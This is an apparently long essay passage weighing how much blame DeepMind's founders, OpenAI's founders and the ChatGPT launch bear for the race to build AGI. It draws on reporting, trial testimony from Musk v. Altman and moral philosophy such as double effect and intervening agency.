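Someone who wants to judge an old decision fairly could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the date of the decision and set aside everything written later, including the memories of people who say they knew what would happen.
2. State the harm in terms that somebody could have used then. "A second well-funded lab will make the first one hurry" is specific enough. "ChatGPT will alarm Google" is too specific.
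3. Find out what the decision-makers had read and heard, and what they could easily have learned by asking.
4. Collect reassurances as well as warnings, and look for confident predictions that failed. This gives a better idea of how much weight a warning deserved.
5. Imagine that things had turned out differently, and explain why. If it is easy to explain why OpenAI ran out of money in 2018 and changed nothing, its success was less predictable than it now seems.
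6. Estimate a range for how much the act raised the risk, and compare it with the benefits that the decision-makers could reasonably expect and with the alternatives they had.
7. Apply the same standard to people whose gambles paid off. A lab that took a reckless risk in 2015 and then failed without harming anyone deserves criticism too.

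## DeepMind's founding and sale to Google as a first move

DeepMind was the first of today's leading labs and had almost no competitors when it was founded in 2010, so it is an unlikely candidate for having started a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger arises when a second team enters.

Still, someone can start a race before there is anybody to race against. Suppose a farmer drills the first deep well in a dry valley. His neighbours realise that the water under their own land may soon be gone, so they drill too. Whether he is to blame depends on whether he could have expected this and whether he had another way to get water. If he later sells the well to a bottling company, the neighbours have more to fear, and he has to justify the sale as well. DeepMind's founders similarly decided to build AGI and then, four years later, to sell the company to Google.

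### A company without a product

In 2010, when few people were interested in AI of any kind, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman were looking for money to build AGI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) recounts that Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet the investor Peter Thiel, to whom the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced him. Thiel's firm invested about $2.25 million. According to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese history of DeepMind, the firm received almost half the company in return, which valued DeepMind at roughly $5 million. Huxiu compares the investment to buying a lottery ticket and suspects that Thiel simply liked unpopular bets.

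Musk invested next. Over lunch at SpaceX, he told Hassabis that he planned to settle Mars in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there and destroy them. Musk had not thought of that, and soon bought a stake to be closer to the technology. In 2013 DeepMind raised another $25 million, more than half of it from Solina Chau, who represented the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. But Thiel now hesitated to invest more, partly because AI was becoming popular.

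DeepMind's money did not go far because large companies had begun to compete for researchers. In late 2012, Hinton and two of his students auctioned themselves after the Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million. DeepMind bid too but soon dropped out, and Google won with $44 million, far more than DeepMind raised in its whole 2013 funding round. Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous, but he now decided that he had to sell.

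### What Google bought and what it promised

Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. The founders required that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered the founders more money but rejected these conditions. Google accepted them. It could also supply the computing power that Hassabis thought AGI would require and spare him repeated fundraising.

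Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself. According to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), he told Hassabis in a Skype call that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," meaning Larry Page, Google's chief executive. Hassabis chose Google anyway. Musk may have helped bring about the sale by boasting to Page about his own investment in DeepMind.

Google confirmed the purchase in January 2014 but never disclosed the price. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* put it at $400 million, while Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported more than $500 million. The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014) gave a price worth about $660 million at the time, close to the $650 million in most later accounts. DeepMind had about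 50 employees and had never sold a product, so Google paid between $8 million and $13 million per employee.

### The hope for a single careful team

Hassabis hoped that a single project would build AGI. He imagined the best researchers in the world working together in a secluded place, like the physicists of the Manhattan Project, until they had made AI safe. With no close competitors, they could take their time. Selling to Google fitted this plan quite well, since Google already employed many of the best researchers and could afford to hire more.

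The plan was weak because it required everyone else to accept whoever ran the project. A single team can prevent a race if potential rivals trust it, but rivals who don't will fear its success and have a reason to start their own teams. Hassabis believed he was the scientist best placed to develop AI safely, according to people who know him, but several other researchers and entrepreneurs believed the same of themselves.

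The board that Google had promised might have won their trust. It first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk, Page, Hassabis, Eric Schmidt of Google and the investor Reid Hoffman attended. Suleyman warned that people who lost their work to AI would come after its makers with pitchforks, and Schmidt replied that new jobs had always replaced old ones. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, the biographer Sebastian Mallaby recounts this exchange to Mounk.

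The board never met again. Musk thought it was "basically bullshit", and within four months he and Hoffman were backing OpenAI. Hassabis was furious, because he had invited them in good faith and believed they had used what they heard to compete with him. But the meeting probably did not cause OpenAI's founding, and was at most a missed chance to change Musk's mind. Altman had already proposed a new lab to Musk by email that spring, and in July Musk had quarrelled with Page, who accused him of favouring humans over the digital life of the future.

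### Years of asking for independence

DeepMind's founders then tried to negotiate the independence that the sale had not secured. When Google reorganised under a parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate unit. Alphabet's executives refused because they considered AI too important and DeepMind had only one customer, Google. In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away.

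Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* reports that Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent, and that lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years. Hoffman had been at the SpaceX meeting before he became involved with OpenAI. Google ended talks on the plan in April 2021. Mallaby, who obtained leaked documents about the talks, told Mounk that they failed because Google would not give independent outsiders a say over its technology. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reported that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

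DeepMind's founders lost most of their bargaining power when they sold the company. In 2013 they could have refused to sell unless Google met their terms, but after the sale they could only threaten to leave, and Google would keep the company if they did. DeepMind's later successes didn't restore that power, because Google became less willing to let outsiders control the technology as it grew more valuable.

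Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Hassabis planned to be an "AGI dictator". The long campaign for outside oversight is evidence against this, because a would-be dictator would not want an independent board to have the final say. However, breaking away from Google would also have given Hassabis more power, so people who already distrusted him could see the campaign as a bid for control.

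### The offer Hassabis declined

Around 2019 Hassabis had a chance to make the race less dangerous. Over dinner in Silicon Valley, an OpenAI executive proposed that if either lab came close to AGI, it should tell the other, and the two should then work together. Four people familiar with the episode described the proposal as a joint venture offer, meant to ensure that neither lab cut corners on safety. Hassabis declined, preferring that DeepMind go ahead on its own.

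Hassabis's refusal to promise to join forces near the end of the race is awkward for his defenders. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended joint projects in 2013, and such a promise was the closest available option to the single team he had favored. His refusal suggests that he wanted one project mainly if he could lead it. He had also reportedly told his staff that DeepMind's technology was better than its competitors', and a lab that expects to win has less to gain from joining forces.

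He also had reasons to be wary. His guests in 2015 had become his rivals, and OpenAI was gaining a powerful partner in Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 and might have objected to helping Google. Google might also have objected to the agreement. It is unclear how the labs would have decided that one of them was "close" to AGI, or what would have happened if one had kept quiet. The agreement might have collapsed when it was needed. But even a weak agreement would have given the two labs more reason to keep talking than turning it down did.

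### Hassabis after the race began

Hassabis still supports cooperation and has long advocated an international body for AI modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Mallaby describes a body that would set policies, which national governments might enforce. This resembles Hassabis's original hope, except that governments would do what he once expected a single lab to do. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes him on the "precious window before AGI arrives".

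On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He told staff that he was changing roles because AGI was close. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Google's chief executive but does not have the title of CEO. Cai reported in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that senior leaders of Google's cloud business welcomed the change as good for selling AI. In Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), several engineers said they feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

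The other condition of the sale also looks weak. Sen (2026) mentions a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*. If the engineers are right, DeepMind's remaining independence depended more on Hassabis personally than on any rule, which is a poor safeguard for a technology he expected to outlast his career.

### The charge, premise by premise

The case against DeepMind runs roughly as follows:

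1. The founding of DeepMind proved that AGI could be a business.
2. The sale put the leading AGI project inside a giant company whose power others feared.
3. That fear produced rival labs.

The first premise overstates the founding's influence. DeepMind was not much of a business in 2010, and even its later revenue, more than $7.8 billion in the five years to 2024, came entirely from other parts of Google. The founding showed only that a few rich people would risk a few million dollars on AGI. The sale showed investors how much a lab without a product could be worth. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so its founders were hardly copying a business model. They did benefit from several early members who had worked at DeepMind. Some of those members' former colleagues say that they replicated DeepMind's plans, which OpenAI denies.

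DeepMind's founders may also have been replaceable. GoodAI followed only four years later, though a lab with DeepMind's talent might have taken longer to appear.

The second premise is true, but Google would have been powerful in AI without DeepMind. It had started its own research group, Google Brain, in 2011, and it employed Hinton. Nine days after Google confirmed the sale, *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (Kopytoff, 2014) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook also had big AI projects. This supports the defence that deep learning, the method behind Hinton's success, was attracting large companies anyway.

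That defence answers only part of the charge. The analysts Kopytoff quoted expected AI to improve search results, advertisements and photo tagging. These companies were competing over products, much as they did over phones. DeepMind openly wanted to build AGI, and buying it gave Google a stake in a contest that people could imagine someone winning permanently. Google might have reached that goal by itself, but Musk would then have had a less obvious target for his fear.

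There is good evidence that fear played a part in OpenAI's founding, as the third premise claims. Musk distrusted Page's views on AI and feared that DeepMind would win, and some of the researchers who left DeepMind for OpenAI thought a non-profit would be safer than Alphabet. But Metz and colleagues add that Musk was angry at losing DeepMind, which he had tried to buy, so he may have helped found OpenAI simply because he wanted a lab. The premise is much weaker for later companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about it. DeepMind is part of the history that led to their departure, but its founders could hardly have foreseen a quarrel inside a rival that did not yet exist.

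Musk and Altman also chose to compete. Hassabis still bears some responsibility, because he had helped cause Musk's fear. He raised money by telling people that AGI was coming, that it would matter more than anything else, and that it could destroy humanity. Anyone who believed this would care who owned DeepMind.

### The founding and the sale as separate decisions

Founding DeepMind deserves little blame for the race. It added one small company to an almost empty field, and even a well-informed person in 2010 would have struggled to say who would compete with it, although Legg feared an arms race by 2011. The founders are harder to defend against the charge that they tried to build something Legg thought might well cause human extinction. They would have needed to justify that even if nobody had competed with them. Suleyman's justification was that the benefits were huge and that the aim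 should be to reduce the dangers without stopping the work.

The sale is harder to defend because Musk had already told Hassabis that he did not want Page to control AI. Musk also had the money and the desire to own a lab. Hassabis could have expected that selling to Google would frighten someone capable of responding, though he could not have predicted OpenAI.

His alternatives were not obviously better. A sale to Facebook would have been just as frightening, and Facebook would have refused the conditions. If Musk had bought DeepMind, he might have struggled to pay for enough computing power, and Google would have had a reason to fear him. OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enormous sums without selling themselves outright, but investors in 2013 had not seen what AI could do, and Thiel was already hesitating. If DeepMind had stayed independent, it might have fallen behind Google Brain, and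 there would still have been a race, led by less cautious people.

The founders' clearest mistake was accepting a promise they could not enforce. They could have asked for the right to buy DeepMind back if the board failed, or for outside directors whom Google could not replace. Google might have refused, but the founders would then have had to choose between safeguards and computing power before the sale, while they could still refuse to sell. They deserve credit for asking for conditions at all, and for spending years trying to make Google keep to them.

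## The founding of OpenAI and the weight of good intentions

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. By the end of the year they had announced OpenAI.

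OpenAI's founders wanted to keep one company from controlling AGI, an aim few people would object to. But they could have foreseen that a second well-funded lab would make the first one hurry. OpenAI's founding is therefore a good test case for how much a good aim reduces blame for a foreseeable bad effect.

### From a private email to a billion dollars

Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a non-profit. In June he added that safety should be a "first-class requirement", and that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology in doubtful cases. He also had a letter about regulation, but wanted to release it only after the lab was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

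On 22 November, Greg Brockman, who was helping to set up the lab, sent Musk a draft of its announcement. Brockman hoped to enter the field as "a neutral group" that would collaborate widely and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company winning. Musk answered the same evening that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

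OpenAI received far less than that in its early years. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) puts Musk's own contribution at about $38 million, and *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (The Verge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 2016 tax return lists revenue of about $13 million. The announcement therefore mattered more as a signal than as a statement of OpenAI's budget. Musk wrote that its main purpose was to attract talent, and it showed the best researchers that Google had a serious challenger. A group that only wanted to collaborate would have had less need to appear well funded.

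The bidding for OpenAI's recruits began before its public launch. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make them "massive counteroffers" to try to kill the new lab. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The rumour may have exaggerated DeepMind's plans, but OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000 the next day.

Musk's fear of DeepMind grew in 2016. In February he guessed that its chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with him. He wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency". Three days later he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. In April he asked the head of Nvidia for an early supercomputer, calling OpenAI a non-profit that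 was "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". By December he suspected that making OpenAI a non-profit had been a mistake, because people there felt less urgency.

### Beating Google, as the trial told it

In 2024 Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's non-profit mission. He also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor. The trial, which opened in Oakland in April 2026, was mainly about money and promises, but it produced much testimony about racing.

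Brockman testified that Musk left OpenAI in February 2018 because he thought it could not compete with Google, and that he planned to build AGI at Tesla instead. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Brockman recalled Musk telling the staff, "If the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, there's no purpose." Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, said he objected at the same meeting that racing to AGI was unsafe, and that Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, later gave Achiam a jackass trophy. Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth about $30 billion and Achiam's more than $50 million, so both had a reason to present Musk as reckless. Still, the trophy suggests that some of OpenAI's staff already saw the danger of a race in 2018.

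Musk and Altman disagreed about who had betrayed whom, but both had treated keeping up with DeepMind as essential. In October 2020, Altman defended OpenAI's deal with Microsoft by texting Musk that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars" (Field, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, an earlier version of The Verge's list). At the trial, Microsoft's technology chief said that his company had been interested in OpenAI partly because Google seemed to be leaving Microsoft behind. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

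On 18 May the nine jurors decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the evidence was strong enough that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk said he would appeal.

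The legal ground was the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a claim. The jurors did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had done what Musk alleged. "We haven't reached those substantive issues yet," law professor Shubha Ghosh said in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*.

Even a decision on those issues would not have settled whether founding OpenAI was wrong. Musk alleged that OpenAI had abandoned a good purpose, so a jury that agreed with him would have endorsed the founding. Neither side had any reason to argue that OpenAI should never have existed.

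### The doctrine of double effect

Philosophers have an old rule for acts that have both a good effect and a foreseen bad one. They usually trace this doctrine of double effect to Thomas Aquinas, who used similar reasoning about killing in self-defence. It permits such an act if four conditions hold:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
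3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

For example, a doctor may give a dying patient morphine for pain even if it might shorten the patient's life, but may not kill the patient to end the pain, because then the death would be the means of relieving it.

Founding a research lab is not wrong in itself. The objection that trying to build AGI is wrong applies equally to DeepMind and has nothing to do with competition.

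The founders probably did not want their rivals to become reckless either. Musk would presumably have been delighted if DeepMind had slowed down. In February 2018 his adviser Shivon Zilis urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis, and he replied that he doubted he could do so meaningfully.

It is hard to say whether competition was a means or a side effect, because the founders had two ideas of how OpenAI would protect the world. One was to build AGI first and share it. Under that plan, a rival speeding up would only be an obstacle. The other was to prevent anyone from dominating. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a Wired fact-checker, suggesting that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep a bad actor in check. Musk later wrote of a "counterweight" to Google. This plan could work only if OpenAI roughly matched DeepMind's capabilities, which meant competing closely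 with it.

But competition itself need not be the harm. Suppose an islander distrusts the owner of the only ferry and starts a second one. Her ferry has to compete with his, or passengers will still depend on him. She doesn't need the two captains to race through fog, even if she can see that they might. OpenAI's founders can likewise say that they needed a rival to DeepMind but didn't need that rival to be careless.

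This defence works better for DeepMind's haste than for OpenAI's own. Musk called for urgency at OpenAI because he thought it would lose otherwise, so OpenAI's speed was part of the plan. If that speed made OpenAI less careful, the founders were taking a risk as a means to their end. (How closely a harm must be tied to someone's means before it counts as intended is a long-standing problem for the doctrine.)

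Some philosophers add that a person must try to reduce the bad effect, even at some sacrifice. OpenAI's founders can point to two such efforts. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The offer to DeepMind around 2019 had a similar aim. But both came after OpenAI had spent more than two years trying to catch up, and OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival deserved its help.

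### Whether a monopoly was worse than a race

The best defence of the founding is that a monopoly on AGI was a greater danger than a race. Nobody could vote out the owners of a company that dominated the world, and Google's Larry Page seemed not to share Elon Musk's fear of AI. OpenAI, by contrast, would have no shareholders demanding profits and would distribute its technology widely.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues helps show what this defence requires. In that model, a lone team takes every precaution, while two fully hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's capability run a 50% risk of disaster (with µ = 1). Let a safe AGI built by OpenAI be worth 1, a disaster 0, and a safe AGI built by Google v. Leaving Google alone is then worth v. With two teams, each equally likely to win, the expected value is

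0.5 × (1 + v)/2 = (1 + v)/4

This is more than v only if v is below one third, so a bystander should have welcomed OpenAI only if a safe AGI would be worth less than a third as much in Google's hands as in OpenAI's. The model favors Google because it ignores the chance that a monopolist would also be careless. If Google alone had a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the limit on v would rise to about 45%.

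The result depends on how hostile the two teams are. If they are only half as hostile, both take full precautions, and even a slight preference for OpenAI justifies founding it. This is awkward for Musk, because the more he feared a victory by DeepMind, the more reason he had to start a rival, but the more dangerous that rival would be.

Non-profit status did not solve this problem, because people at a lab without shareholders can be just as afraid of losing. Musk complained that people at the non-profit felt less urgency, which is some evidence that the structure slowed OpenAI down a little.

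Openness was a weak safeguard too, because the founders already regarded it as temporary less than a month after the launch. The Verge reports that in January 2016 Hassabis sent Musk a warning that open-sourcing AI could be very dangerous, with a link to Alexander's essay. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to his colleagues that they could share less as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI did not entirely hide this plan, since Brockman also acknowledged in his draft for Wired that giving research away might not always be best.

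The strongest criticism of OpenAI's founding plan is that it assumed the race it helped to create. Altman argued in his email that since nobody could stop AI, someone other than Google should build it first. He did not mention that people might slow AI down, or that a second contender might speed it up. The founders then gave up their safeguards to keep competing. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Donations seemed unlikely to pay for further expansion, and in 2019 OpenAI created a company that capped investors' returns, a limit it removed in 2025.

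OpenAI's lawyers may be right that it could not have competed otherwise, but that weakens the original defence. If OpenAI could keep up with Google only by becoming more like Google, its founders could not rely on its differences from Google to justify a second competitor.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first researchers, warned Musk of a related danger in January 2018, after moving to Tesla. If OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing, he wrote, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free".

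The criticism goes too far if it implies that OpenAI created Google's ambitions. In the same month that he asked for 5,000 processors, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000. OpenAI had 600, so Google is very unlikely to have bought its processors out of fear of OpenAI. For its first few years, OpenAI was mostly racing against a company that could ignore it. Apart from the bidding for researchers, the emails contain much better evidence that OpenAI hurried because of DeepMind than the reverse.

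### Stated, actual and mixed motives

So far, this section has assumed that the reasons OpenAI's founders gave for starting it were the ones that moved them. Most people who start something ambitious have mixed motives, and may not know which of them would have been enough alone. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, the trial between the two men was about whether either could put safety ahead of money and control.

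Private remarks are better evidence of motives than public ones, provided the writer was not trying to win over the reader. Musk had little to gain by telling Brockman that DeepMind was causing him stress, so his fear was probably real. Altman's email of May 2015 is weaker evidence of Altman's motives, because he was pitching to Musk, who was very rich and already feared Google.

The founders' sacrifices are also evidence of their intentions. Sutskever left Google, and another founding researcher, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year, several times what OpenAI paid. They probably didn't join OpenAI mainly for the money. Musk's $38 million was a large gift but a small part of his fortune.

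The best evidence of motive comes from occasions when two possible motives would lead to different acts. In 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. If Musk had only wanted to keep any one person from controlling AGI, he should have been wary of controlling it himself, but he asked for a majority of the shares and for initial control. He told the court that his stake would have shrunk as other investors joined, but Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him at the time that absolute control was clearly "extremely important" to him. He held back his quarterly donations of $5 million during the negotiations. When they could not agree, he left OpenAI's board and turned to Tesla, although he kept making smaller monthly payments to OpenAI until 2020. Someone who feared DeepMind or wanted his own lab might have turned to Tesla, but someone who cared mainly about openness and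 non-profit status would not have.

In the same letter, Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Altman testified that he had resisted Musk's demands because nobody should control AGI alone, "no matter how good their intents are". He held no shares in OpenAI as late as 2022, which is evidence against greed but not against a desire for power. Ngo similarly judges Altman's stated concerns by his actions, complaining that he warned of a glut of chips while planning to build more.

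Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return had been driving their own decisions. Brockman had also written in his journal that summer that a for-profit OpenAI would take him to $1 billion. But these documents come from two years after the founding, and their motives may have changed by then. In 2015 nobody could have expected to become a billionaire by working for a non-profit.

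Philosophers disagree about how much good intentions matter. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon have argued that whether an act is permissible usually depends on the reasons for and against it, not on the agent's state of mind. On this view, good intentions may improve our opinion of OpenAI's founders, but they usually cannot make an otherwise wrong decision permissible.

Motives also affect which alternatives people consider. In 2015 Hassabis was trying to make DeepMind more independent of Google. Someone who feared only Page could have offered to help pay for that, as Hoffman later did. Altman could have released his letter on regulation before founding a lab. Neither course was sure to work, and Musk distrusted Hassabis as well as Page. But both would have left someone else in charge, so founders who wanted the leading role had a reason not to examine them closely. A good aim reduces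 people's blame most when they have honestly checked whether their plan serves it.

### Whether OpenAI's path was inevitable

Altman's justification began with the claim that AI was inevitable. The journalist Karen Hao rejects at least part of this in her book *Empire of AI*. She calls everything OpenAI did "the opposite of inevitable", and attributes the rush to build ever larger models to OpenAI's billionaire backers, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. In C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*, she says that this form of AI did not have to exist.

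Mallaby leans more towards inevitability. According to *No, the people who are building AI don't know what they are*, The Wire's review of his history of DeepMind, he records that every experiment in governing AI failed, including OpenAI's non-profit board and Hassabis's plan for an AI version of CERN. If safeguards failed no matter who designed them, the pressure on the labs may matter more than the character of their founders.

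Hao is right that the founding itself depended on a few people. On the day of the launch, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman reported Sutskever's promise little more than an hour before the announcement. In 2023 Altman texted Musk, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He was trying to placate Musk, but Musk's money and fame clearly helped.

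Large models did not necessarily depend on the same few people. Companies were already scaling up in 2017, when Sutskever noted that Google had recently used a hundred times the typical amount of computing power to improve one model, and that Facebook had trained another on 256 processors at once. But having the hardware was not enough, since Google had far more processors than OpenAI and still did not make the bet on language models that produced GPT-3. Cottier's estimate that someone else would have reached the same point within 1 to 18 months suggests that OpenAI had a real choice, but that its effect on the technology might have been brief.

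The failure of safeguards is also weak evidence that the race was inevitable. OpenAI's non-profit structure came under strain because OpenAI was competing with DeepMind, and DeepMind's attempts at independence failed after its founders had sold it to Google. Competing and selling were also choices, and the safeguards might have come under less pressure if people had chosen differently.

Hao and Mallaby may be partly talking about different things. Some race to build AGI could have been very likely by 2015 because so many rich companies wanted better AI, while its speed and its focus on enormous language models still depended on OpenAI. In that case, the founders cannot defend everything they did by saying that AI was coming anyway. And if no organization could have resisted the pressure to compete, they should not have expected a non-profit to do so.

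## The launch of ChatGPT and responsibility for how rivals react

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and within three weeks Google's management had declared an emergency. Google's managers decided for themselves to hurry, so blaming OpenAI for Google's haste means blaming it for other people's free choice. Philosophers and lawyers use the term "intervening agency" for a choice like this, which comes between an act and its result.

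### A demo that staff expected few people to use

On launch day, Altman described ChatGPT as "an early demo" and "very much a research release", in posts that Willison (2025) collected. OpenAI already had a much better model, GPT-4, which had finished training in August. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that the older model behind ChatGPT looked so bad by comparison that he couldn't imagine anyone wanting it. OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to test it, but he wanted to launch it anyway so that the company's servers and software would be ready for GPT-4's release.

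OpenAI employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, according to a report that Willison (2023) quotes. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people signed up within five days. Many employees who had not worked on the launch, including some in safety roles, did not notice it.

According to an online *Book review* of Mallaby's history of DeepMind, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. This account and Brockman's may both be true. Brockman's would explain why OpenAI released a model it thought poor, and Mallaby's why it did so in November. But only Mallaby's clearly describes racing, because in it OpenAI launched early for fear that a competitor would be first, rather than to test its servers.

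The rumour also weakens the defence that nobody could have predicted ChatGPT's success. The bets are good evidence that OpenAI did not foresee the size of the reaction. But if a rumour about a rival's chatbot hurried OpenAI, its leaders had reason to think that releasing a chatbot might hurry others. Brockman also says it was obvious that GPT-4 would change the world, so he expected a similar shock, only later and from a better model.

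### What the board knew

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's non-profit board at the time, told a podcast in 2024 that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). Altman and Brockman were also directors, so her complaint concerned the others. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported her testimony for the 2026 trial between Musk and Altman, in which she said this had not surprised her because she was used to the board not being well informed. They also reported that another director, Musk's former adviser Shivon Zilis, testified that the whole board had objected strongly to not being told about "that whole massive thing" beforehand.

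Calling the launch "massive" relies on hindsight. Few companies would consult their directors about a demo that they expected 100,000 people to try. Toner's criticism is harder to answer because she described a pattern of behavior that led her to believe Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. OpenAI had given its board the job of putting its mission ahead of its business. If the directors had heard about the launch in advance, one of them might have asked how Google would respond, though perhaps nobody would have. A company has a weaker excuse for overlooking such questions if it didn't consult the people whose job is to raise them.

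### Google's code red and OpenAI's

Hemmadi (2022), in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*, relayed on 21 December that Google's leaders had declared a "code red", which the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz compared to pulling the fire alarm. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of many groups, and the company had moved people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build AI products in time for a conference in May. Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023) reported that Google also called in its founders, who had stepped back from the company in 2019.

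In January 2023 Microsoft announced that it would invest $10 billion in OpenAI, ten times its 2019 investment. ChatGPT's popularity probably made so large a sum easier to justify, but Microsoft might well have invested without it, because its leaders had seen GPT-4 before ChatGPT's launch. Altman had demonstrated the model at a dinner at Bill Gates's house on 24 August 2022, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and some of the company's leading researchers.

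Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology, the next day. According to *ChatGPT creator aims jab at ‘lethargic’ Google* (Taylor, 2023), on 8 February Bard made a mistake in its first public outing and Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, a week after GPT-4 came out. About a month later Hassabis, who had once hoped that a single unhurried team would build AGI, told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn".

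Three years after ChatGPT launched, OpenAI came under pressure from Google. On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he postponed advertising and other projects to improve ChatGPT, and promised a new reasoning model within about a week. OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, so it needed to avoid looking like it was losing. Postponing advertising harms nobody, but rushing out a model because a rival has just released one is what people blame OpenAI for provoking Google to do.

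### When another person's choice breaks the chain

The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré thought that another person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal link between an earlier act and a harm. In their example, a man drops a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a fire. As the flames are about to die out, a second man, acting independently, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. They held that the second man, not the first, caused the forest fire. By this reasoning, Google, not OpenAI, caused any harm that resulted from Google's reaction to the launch of ChatGPT.

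However, they did not count every choice as free. In an English case decided in 1773, a young man threw a lighted firework into a covered market. It landed on a stall, and a bystander threw it away to protect himself and the goods. It landed on a second stall, whose owner threw it away for the same reason, and it exploded in the face of a man named Scott, who lost an eye. The court held the first thrower liable because the other two had only been protecting themselves.

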